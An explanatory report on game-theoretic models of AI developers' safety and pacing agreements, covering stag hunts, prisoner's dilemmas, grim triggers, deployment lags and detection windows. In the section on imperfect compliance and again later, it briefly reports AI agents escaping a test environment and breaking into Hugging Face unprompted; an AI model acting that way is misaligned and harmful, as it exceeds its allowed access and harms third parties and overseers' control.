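# Game theory and safety agreements between AI developers: design for bounded rationality and imperfect compliance

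## Safety agreements between AI developers and the game theory used to study them

In a safety agreement, AI developers commit to share safety information, accept evaluation of their models, or limit how fast they develop them. The most important parties are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Whether an agreement holds depends on what each company expects the others to do. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices that depend on such expectations. Most of its results describe players who calculate without error and expect their rivals to do the same. Real companies do not meet that standard, so economists and psychologists have also modeled fallible players and observed people playing such games in the laboratory.

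The heads of two frontier developers discussed slowing AI development at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In another session, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wished for five to ten years of preparation instead of the one or two he expected, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start their model of the AI race from these remarks, which they take as a sign that a developer would gladly slow down as long as the others did too.

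Amodei's doubt was narrower than that makes it sound. In the transcript that the World Economic Forum published, he is talking about "geopolitical adversaries", and China in particular. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips there, he went on, the competition left over would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out. (The transcript also has Hassabis, where *Racing to Ruin* and Transformer have Amodei, saying of a slower pace: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Speech-recognition software made the transcript, so it may be wrong. Both men had said much the same in other words.)

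Two rivals wanted more time, and one thought they could arrange it between themselves, but they announced no agreement. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was urging the whole industry to slow down, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

### What a developer gives up and what a rival can check

Sharing safety information is usually the promise that requires the least sacrifice from a developer, though the sacrifice depends on the information. Publishing a better way of testing models does a company little harm, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts it as part of Anthropic's strategy because other companies can then adopt the technique. Reporting an accident is more damaging because customers and opposing lawyers will also read the report. Letting competitors review a model before release, as Musk has proposed according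 to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, is more damaging still because it shows them how far the developer has got. Whatever the information, a rival can examine only what it receives, so a quarter without incident reports may mean that no incidents occurred or that the developer didn't report them.

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls and monitoring work as intended. But the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so when two companies pass their audits, their rivals cannot tell whether the auditors checked for the same things.

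Amodei wants a more intrusive arrangement, in which embedded evaluators from outside the company have continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to the essay as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A rival still couldn't inspect anything itself, so it would have to trust the evaluator's competence and independence, and it would learn only what the evaluator is free to publish.

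Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it altogether. Amodei maintains this distinction, and in November 2026 he still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models pacing mathematically. Each firm chooses a development speed between zero and one, safety advances at a fixed speed within that range, and disaster becomes possible only when the most capable model is ahead of safety. When two firms pace, both develop at the same speed as safety.

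In a pacing agreement, a developer gives up the thing it competes on, and its rivals are least able to check compliance because they see the models it releases but not the ones it uses internally. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay before internal capability becomes visible makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. That is why Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. It was also unclear when the September call came out whether antitrust enforcers would allow competitors to agree to slow down, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted.

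### Two companies and one choice

Suppose companies A and B each decide once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives their payoffs, with A's first. Each payoff covers everything the company cares about and already accounts for the risk of disaster.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

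If A is sure that B will hold back, A does best to hold back too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If A is sure that B will race, A does best to race, because it gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B. Both holding back and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its strategy alone. In a third equilibrium, each company chooses at random and holds back with probability two-thirds. This one is fragile, because if either company becomes slightly more likely to race, the other does better to race outright. In general, each company wants to hold back if and only if the other is likely enough to do so. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a hare.

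Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above 2/3. If A puts the probability at 60 per cent, it expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would much prefer that neither company did.

The two-thirds threshold is much harder to meet when there are more companies. Suppose there are six, the number that signed the White House accord, and a single racer is enough to spoil the outcome for those that hold back. If a company is 90 per cent sure that each of its five rivals will hold back, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. That is below two thirds, so the company races. To hold back, it would have to be more than 92 per cent sure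 of each rival.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever its estimate of *p*, and the only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each.

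The change between the two games is gradual. When a lone racer's payoff, *x*, is from 2 up to 4, holding back requires *p* to be above 2/(6 − *x*). This threshold is two thirds when *x* is 3 and 80 per cent when *x* is 3.5. It approaches certainty as *x* approaches 4, and beyond 4 no degree of confidence is enough.

People who write about AI disagree over which game the developers are in. Transformer's report from Davos called it a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Racing to Ruin*, make it depend on the danger. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does, and when the risk is high it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division for countries racing towards AI that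 can replace human thought in most work: cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of the technology exceed the advantage of getting it first. Hassabis's answer at Davos fits a stag hunt better, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma who knew that everyone else would stop would carry on. (He was answering a hypothetical question in front of an audience, which is weak evidence about what his company would do.)

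Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that in a coordination game, where the players mainly need to settle on the same outcome, an agreement needs no monitoring or enforcement once the parties have reached it, because whoever departs from it suffers too. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to watch for defection and penalize it. But the economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises can be worthless even in a stag hunt, and his objection applies to the table above. Suppose B secretly intends to race. It still gets 3 instead of 2 if A holds back, so B would promise to hold back whether it meant to or not, and A learns nothing from the promise. On this argument, the developers need some way to check one another even if they all prefer to slow down.

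### Playing more than once

Developers train one model after another, and each can respond to what the other did last time. A developer following a trigger strategy cooperates until it observes a breach and then punishes it. In the "grim" version, the punishment never ends. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lone racer receives 5. If each company values a payoff in the next period at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now, and both follow the grim strategy, a company that keeps holding back receives 4 in every period. One that races gets 5 once and 2 in every period afterwards. Holding back is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or when *d* is at least 1/3. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in the repeated game if both companies have a moderate concern for their future, although it is not an equilibrium in a single round.

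The calculation generously assumes that the rival notices the breach by the next period and that there is a next period. The fraction *d* covers both impatience and the chance that the game ends, through a disaster or because one side's lead becomes unbeatable. The simplest model of Abraham and colleagues has one round, in which exactly one country gets the technology, so the loser has no later chance to punish anyone. Repetition does not remove the bad outcome either, since racing for ever is also an equilibrium if both companies expect it.

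### What "rational" assumes

A fully rational player in these models knows the payoffs, chooses the best reply to what it expects the other player to do, and never makes a mistake. Common knowledge of rationality adds that each player knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The later steps can change what the players do. Suppose A and B are both sensible companies facing the stag hunt, but A believes there is a 40 per cent chance that B is reckless and will race regardless. Then A's estimate of *p* is at most 60 per cent, so A races. Or suppose A knows that B is sensible but thinks B has this same 40 per cent doubt about A. Then A expects B to race, and races too. In the second case, neither company is reckless or believes the other is, and A races only because it is mistaken about what B believes.

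Even if it were common knowledge that both companies are rational, they could not work out which equilibrium to expect, since racing and holding back are each a sensible response to something the other might do. The problem is worse when each company has private information, such as how capable its unreleased models are, because the standard solution then requires each to know the other's prior probabilities. Torges worries that many priors are reasonable and that there is no rule for choosing among them.

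Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, objected that nobody chooses like this. In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), he described a chooser with limited information and computing power who looks through the options in turn and takes the first one that is good enough. A developer that chooses this way and would settle for a payoff of 2 will race, because racing guarantees that payoff, without working out the two-thirds threshold. Simon later called the general idea bounded rationality. It covers choices made with limited information, attention and calculation, which lead people to use rules of thumb, make errors and misjudge rivals. From the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that many errors of judgement are systematic, so they may not cancel out. Economists have since included error in the definition of equilibrium. In a quantal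 response equilibrium, players are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones.

A further difficulty is that a company is not a single decision-maker. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a firm is a coalition of people with different aims, who often deal with conflicts between those aims one at a time and never settle them. Frontier developers fit this description. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition for government help in pacing development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). A game-theoretic model that gives each company a single payoff may therefore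 leave out differences within the company. The chief executive who signs an agreement, the investors who want revenue and the engineer who starts the training run may each value the outcomes differently.

### Falling short without cheating

Imperfect compliance includes partial, late or mistaken performance of an agreement, as well as deliberate cheating. "On Compliance" (Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, 1993) argues that states usually break treaties because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or change takes time, and that they rarely decide to cheat. AI adds a new way to fall short, because a developer could break an agreement without anyone there choosing to. The White House accord, for example, asks companies to make sure that their models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. An incident like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 could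 breach such an undertaking. Its AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, although nobody had told them to attack it.

A rival usually sees the lapse but has to guess the reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B is secretly racing, and B then misses the deadline for an evaluation. A company that is honestly holding back misses one deadline in ten, and a secret racer misses nine in ten. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is honest falls from 95 per cent to about 68 per cent, just above the two thirds that A needs in the stag hunt, so A should keep holding back. If B misses the next deadline too, the chance falls to 19 per cent and A should race. The grim strategy would have ended the agreement at the first missed deadline, with a partner that was probably honest. However, a company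 that knows its rival forgives one lapse can miss a deadline deliberately.

### Four kinds of evidence

Equilibrium theory can show that no developer has a reason to break an agreement, given stated payoffs and rules about what each developer can observe. It is most useful for identifying agreements that perfectly rational, purely profit-seeking developers would break, because supporters then need to explain what else would make developers comply. The theory cannot supply the payoffs, and no one has measured whether the payoff to a developer that races alone is closer to 3 or to 5. When a game has two equilibria, the theory often cannot predict which one will occur.

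Models of fallible players test whether a conclusion still holds when players make mistakes, imitate others or misjudge their rivals. Players can fall short of perfect rationality in many ways, so the modeller has to choose the kind and size of error. The weakness of these models is that their results may depend on that choice.

Experiments replace that choice with observation. The experimenter sets the payoffs, so knows which game people are playing, and can change one rule at a time. But the players are often students with an hour to spend and a small sum of money at stake. An exercise in which experts play AI companies is closer to the real decision, but it has fewer players and no real money, and neither method can expose anyone to the risk of a disaster.

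Agreements that companies have made involve real stakes and legal scrutiny, and they show which promises developers are willing to make. But there are few of them, most of those on AI are recent, and secret breaches do not show up in the record. High compliance also doesn't prove that an agreement changed what the parties did. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most of their treaties largely because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. Similarly, a company may comply with an agreement to run safety tests because it was already running them.

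## Equilibrium models: when rational developers race and when they hold back

Nobody has measured what an AI developer gains by racing, but a model can show how its best choice changes with the gain and the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. The firms care only about profit, never miscalculate and see each other's progress at once. Some real companies care about more than profit, and all of them know much less about their rivals' progress.

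### Two firms and a safety line

A speed of zero is a pause, and a speed of one is the fastest a firm can go. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which could mean the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed, *g*, whatever the firms do. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, either stays constant or rises with the firm's distance above safety. A pause does not end the danger until safety catches up, because the models that are too capable still exist.

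Until then, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). Its profit grows with its own progress at a rate set by α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate set by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. Each discounts future profit at a rate *r*, which must exceed α − β so that the value of racing forever stays finite.

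Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. Two pacing firms that start level on the safety line stay there, at speed *g*, and run no risk. If one firm gets ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader either waits for it or races on, whichever pays better. To count as an equilibrium here, a pattern has to leave neither firm with a reason to depart from it in any position, including positions that the firms never expect to reach. (The technical name is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which a firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the state of safety, and not on who did what earlier.)

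### Low, middling and high danger

Theorem 1 of the paper divides the possible hazards into three ranges. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two firms that are level pacing forever. Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium but universal racing is not. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race from the safety line the same value as the rising hazard does.

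Take α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, *r* = 3 and a constant hazard. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. For a company that discounts the future at 20 per cent a year, one unit of time is 15 years, so these are chances of disaster of about 3 and 7 per cent a year. (The same conversion has profits growing by only about 7 per cent a year when both firms race, which is slow for this industry. The numbers are for seeing how the model works and shouldn't be read as estimates.)

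When both firms pace, each one's profit grows at *g*(α − β), or 0.5, and there is no hazard. Pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, per unit of current profit. When both race, profit grows at 1 but each firm also faces the hazard, so racing is worth 1/(2 + hazard). Racing adds 0.5 to growth, so the two values are equal when the hazard is also 0.5, which is the lower cutoff.

At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435. A firm can guarantee itself at least that much by racing, because a firm at full speed from a level start can't be overtaken, and the most its rival can do to reduce its profit is race too. A promise to pace therefore wouldn't hold, but in this range the firms wouldn't want one, because both earn more if both race. This is true even though about 26 per cent of such races end in disaster within the first unit of time and all of them do eventually. Nine-tenths of the value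 of racing arrives in that first unit, and the firms care little about what happens afterwards. Anyone who cares about the later period would have to change the firms' payoffs, because an agreement to pace would benefit neither firm.

The upper cutoff is the hazard above which a leading firm slows down even if its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader drops to speed *g* on the safety line, it removes the danger for as long as it stays in front. Its own progress adds *g*α = 1 to profit growth and its rival's progress subtracts β = 1, so its profit doesn't grow. If it races, its profit grows at 1 but it faces the hazard. It therefore slows down alone once the hazard is above 1. This cutoff is higher than the lower one because a firm that slows alone still loses profit to its rival's full-speed progress, while firms that slow together each lose less to the other's. The gap between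 the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so the more a rival's progress reduces profit, the wider the range of hazards in which racing and pacing are both possible.

At a hazard of 1.2, racing is worth 0.313. A leader that is 0.1 ahead can instead stay on the safety line for 0.2 units of time, until its rival catches up, and then resume racing. This is worth about 0.322, so the leader slows down even though it expects nothing in return, and universal racing is therefore not an equilibrium.

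This argument applies only when one firm is ahead. When the firms are level, a firm that slows down lets its rival take the lead and faces the same danger with less profit. A plan to race from every position, including a level start, fails only because a leader would not want to follow it. If firms see each other's progress with a delay, joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at any level of hazard.

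### Why the middle range depends on expectations

At a hazard of 0.7, racing is worth 0.370 and pacing 0.4, so both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. Suppose one firm is 0.05 ahead and so earns about 16 per cent more than its rival. Racing on is worth 0.370 to the leader. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, slowing down is worth 0.383 if the rival will pace after drawing level, but 0.361 if the rival will keep racing. The technology, the danger and the profits are the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do a tenth of a unit of time from now.

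A grim trigger, under which firms race forever once any firm races, can support the expectation that keeps firms pacing. By Proposition 3, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the grim trigger works if and only if each firm values permanent pacing at least as highly as permanent racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove this result for a much wider class of profit functions than the one above. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. No credible threat is harsher, because no equilibrium gives a firm less than mutual racing does.

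Impatience does less harm here than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a cheat gains for one round before the other player responds. Here the rival reacts at once, so a firm that breaks the agreement gets 0.370 instead of 0.4, with no profitable interval first. With a constant hazard, neither cutoff depends on *r*. Greater patience makes pacing easier to sustain when the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race.

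Faster progress on safety helps more directly. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, where racing was the only equilibrium, pacing becomes one too. At a hazard of 0.7, universal racing stops being an equilibrium once *g* exceeds 0.65. Faster safety work also makes racing less dangerous, because the firms pull away from the safety line more slowly, but it reduces what a firm gains by racing instead of pacing, because the safe pace is quicker. Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is at least as strong as the first. But there is a limit to what safety research can do if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance. With the same α, β and *r*, racing then remains an equilibrium at every safety speed below one as long as the hazard rises by no more than 4 for each unit of distance.

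In the middle range, a leader that is far enough ahead keeps racing, because waiting would give up its lead. At a hazard of 0.7, a leader more than about 0.1 ahead, which earns roughly a third more than its rival, keeps racing even if it is certain that the rival would reciprocate. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the safety line waits no matter how large its lead is.

Starting late also makes it harder for firms to hold back. Two equally advanced firms that are already above the safety line have to pause, and bear the risk, until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.7, they do so only if the wait is at most 0.07 units of time, or about a year on the conversion above. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is nearly three years. If safety is further behind than that, both firms race forever, even in the equilibrium called pacing. Many people who want developers to slow down think capability is already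 well ahead of safety, and they may find this the most discouraging part of the model.

Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe either. In Proposition 2, firms that remember the past can sometimes both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. This requires *r* plus the hazard to be below α, which is not the case in the worked example. When the condition holds, firms that have learned to trust each other could use that trust to take more risk.

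### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

In the simpler RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most work. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Countries at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one with a probability *x* of less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, the game is a coordination problem with two equilibria.

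Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone then gains a country 1.2 before subtracting *c*. If its rival holds back and *c* is 1, the country gets 7.2 by accelerating and 7 by holding back, so it accelerates. If *c* is 2, it gets 6.2 by accelerating and still gets 7 by holding back, so it holds back. But if its rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 1.2 however large *c* is, because the rival has already imposed *c* on both countries and a second country that accelerates adds no further danger.

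The RAND model assumes that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one, so a country that holds back while its rival accelerates doesn't reduce the danger. This explains why racing never disappears in that model, while universal racing disappears in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the danger is high enough. In their model, the leading firm controls the danger and can reduce it by slowing down. Abraham and colleagues list the RAND model's assumption among those to relax, since two accelerating countries may well create more danger than one.

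They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. With *c* at 1 and the same prizes, and ignoring earnings before AGI arrives, a country that breaks a grim-trigger agreement expects 7.2 if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't, both countries accelerate from then on, and the country that broke the agreement expects 6. Keeping the agreement is worth 7, so the agreement holds unless the chance that AGI arrives in that round is above five-sixths. Even a prisoner's dilemma therefore leaves room for restraint while AGI is some way off, provided that each country can see what the other did. Earnings before AGI arrives make restraint easier when careful development pays better, and harder when a country that accelerates alone collects large profits.

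*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reduces the same dispute to how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. If neither side builds superintelligent AI, both get zero. A side that builds it alone either wins *W* or, with probability *q*, loses control and suffers a loss *D*. Building alone has a negative expected value when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), and the game is then a stag hunt. This threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both publicly given probabilities of 10 per cent or more.

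A commenter on the essay objected that decision-makers may value winning far more than it assumes, because advanced AI could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. That would push the threshold back up. The essay also assumes that developers lose nothing by pausing permanently, which a company with investors might dispute.

So these authors agree that greater danger favours restraint. Much of their disagreement is about how large the danger is relative to the prize, and theory can't settle that. But some of it is about timing. Suppose that each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model had to choose full speed or the safe pace once, and then keep to it for ever. Their profit and hazard formulas, with the numbers used above, give these payoffs:

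| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Racing against a firm that paces | Pacing against a firm that races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.270 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.7, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race they each get 0.370, less than the 0.4 they would get if both paced. If the firms can respond to each other, however, pacing is an equilibrium at the same hazard. When one firm starts racing, its rival speeds up too, so the first firm never gets the 0.455 payoff from racing alone.

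Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 argument the LessWrong essay quotes, considers any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence extremely unstable because "breakout" would be too easy, and being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. In other words, rivals would respond too late. If he is right, the payoffs in the table apply, and the developers face a dilemma until the danger is high. If rivals can see a breakout and respond in time, the same developers face a coordination problem. Which problem they face therefore depends on how fast a rival can react.

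Rivals' ability to respond to each other does not always help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeated play, AGI-derived "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike each make the competition worse. The model yields conditions for cooperation only when it includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. Fudenberg and Koh's model does not let firms attack a rival's project, an option governments may have, so its result carries over less easily to states than to companies under one legal system.

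### More firms, and a disaster that nobody can sit out

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) mainly study how the number of companies affects the race, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, safety advances by itself. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

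They also find a critical market size. Below it, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, a firm expects to lose from achieving AGI, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In an invented example, the winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, and everyone loses 40 if there is one. If the winner's AGI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, winning is worth 8.5 − 6, or 2.5. If more competition raises the chance to 25 per cent, winning is worth 7.5 − 10, or −2.5, but a firm that lets another firm win at the same risk expects −10. At that risk, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would still rather build it than let another firm do so.

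One of their results distinguishes this race from the prisoner's dilemma it resembles. If a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival would race just as hard against a cautious firm as against a reckless one. The firms here lack a way to make the commitment believable. A rule that binds everyone supplies it, which gives a profit-seeking company an honest reason to ask for regulation. The company may also have a less creditable reason. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents.

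Rationing chips or other resources has mixed effects in the same model. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. Above the critical number of firms, more resources increase the risk. An agreement that limits computing power might therefore increase risk among three companies but reduce it among ten, though the real critical number is unknown.

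Adding firms would also change Fudenberg and Koh's results. Suppose every additional rival hurt a firm's profit as much as the first. With three firms and the numbers above, joint progress would then add α − 2β = 0 to each firm's profit growth, so the lower cutoff would fall to zero while the upper one stayed at 1. All three firms would be better off pacing at any hazard, but at every hazard up to 1, whether they paced would depend on what each expected its two rivals to do. More competition would give the firms a stronger common interest in slowing down but make it harder for them to rely on each other.

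In the main model, both firms also know the hazard. Suppose instead that one sincerely believes it is 0.4 and the other 0.8. The first values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it races, and the second firm's greater worry does not stop it. An agreement has to be acceptable to the least worried member, and Abraham and colleagues accordingly make cooperation depend on a shared assessment of the risk. A separate problem is that developers can misjudge the hazard in the same direction.

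The assumption that a disaster would ruin both firms alike is convenient because it gives them a common interest. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also considered society's losses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show why caring about the catastrophe may not be enough, since a firm that expects others to go ahead cannot avoid the loss by stopping. The difference is whether one firm's restraint changes the outcome. A leader with a single rival can remove the danger for a while by holding back, so it has more reason to slow down than one company among many.

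*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result by treating AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. It identifies a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though the project has a negative net present value. The paper also offers liability as a remedy, even though a company cannot pay damages after human extinction. The same alignment failure could instead cause an accident that the company survives and has to pay for, a possibility that is left out when every disaster is assumed to ruin everyone. A developer that can't tell in advance which of the two it is risking has a reason to hold back from both, provided that the law makes the company that caused the survivable accident pay for it.

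The remaining assumption is that nobody else enters. If two firms pace and a third, outside the agreement, races past the safety line, the danger returns and the two have given up profit for nothing. Their trigger strategy cannot deter the newcomer, which has no agreement to lose. However, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that when firms deploy AI under safety risk, competition can cause either a race to the bottom or too little entry. Firms sometimes delay to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. A race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike. The type of entrant also matters. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that put safety ahead of speed could lead the private firms to behave more cautiously.

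## Equilibrium models: late detection and doubt about a rival's rationality

The pacing results so far assume that each firm sees its rival's progress at once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, *L*, to allow for models that a company uses internally before release. A new internal model becomes visible to the rival, and starts to earn profit and create danger, only after *L* units of time.

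Suppose both firms follow a grim trigger, and one of them starts racing in secret. Its rival keeps pacing for *L* units of time, until the first model from the secret race appears, and then races too. By then the firm that cheated has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety progress. The lead stays that size because both firms then go at full speed.

With a constant hazard, the cheat's payoff is a weighted average of the value of racing against a firm that paces forever and the value of a race between both firms. In the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, *r* = 3), these values are 0.455 and 0.370 at a hazard of 0.7. The weight on the higher value is 1 − e^(−2.2*L*), where *L* is the lag, so it rises from zero as the lag grows. Pacing is worth 0.4, and cheating matches that when the weight reaches 35 per cent, at a lag of about 0.20. Fudenberg and Koh call this longest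 lag at which the agreement holds *L**.

At a hazard of 0.9 the two values fall to 0.417 and 0.345, and the weight becomes 1 − e^(−2.4*L*). Pacing carries no danger, so it is still worth 0.4. Cheating now matches it only at a weight of 77 per cent, so *L** rises to about 0.61. The cheat's own racing creates danger even before its rival notices, so a higher hazard removes much of the gain from staying hidden. At a hazard of 1, even a race that the rival never discovered would be worth no more than pacing. At that hazard or above, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, and the firms don't need to threaten each other. Below a hazard of 0.5, no lag is short enough to make pacing an equilibrium.

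If one unit of time is 15 years, as before, the two limits are about three and nine years. The example assumes slow growth. If growth, danger and impatience all ran ten times as fast, the limits would be less than four months and about eleven months. Fudenberg and Koh note that a firm can therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, such as through an embedded evaluator. At a hazard of 0.7, cutting the lag from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the value of cheating from 0.411 to 0.387, which is enough to make pacing the better choice.

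The assumption that internal models are harmless until deployment is doubtful, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. If secret models are also dangerous, racing in secret is less attractive to a firm, because it faces the danger before it earns anything. However, its rival unknowingly faces that danger too.

### A response window that shrinks

A fixed lag also leaves out possible changes in the time available to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years of honest pausing, it would need only 5.7 months, because its computing power would have kept growing. The gap between the two countries' models would be the same, so an inspector who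 looked only at capability would not notice that the time had shortened.

Discovering a breach helps only if it happens within that window. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a breakout that its rival fails to answer, and 1 if the rival finds out in time and restarts. A breakout stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent. Deterrence therefore doesn't require near-certain detection, although a country that broke out anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. As the window shrinks, keeping the chance at 32 per cent requires cutting the average time it takes to discover a breach from 31 months to 15. With Gan's illustrative numbers, after 18.9 months the cost of monitoring exceeds what the countries gain from the agreement.

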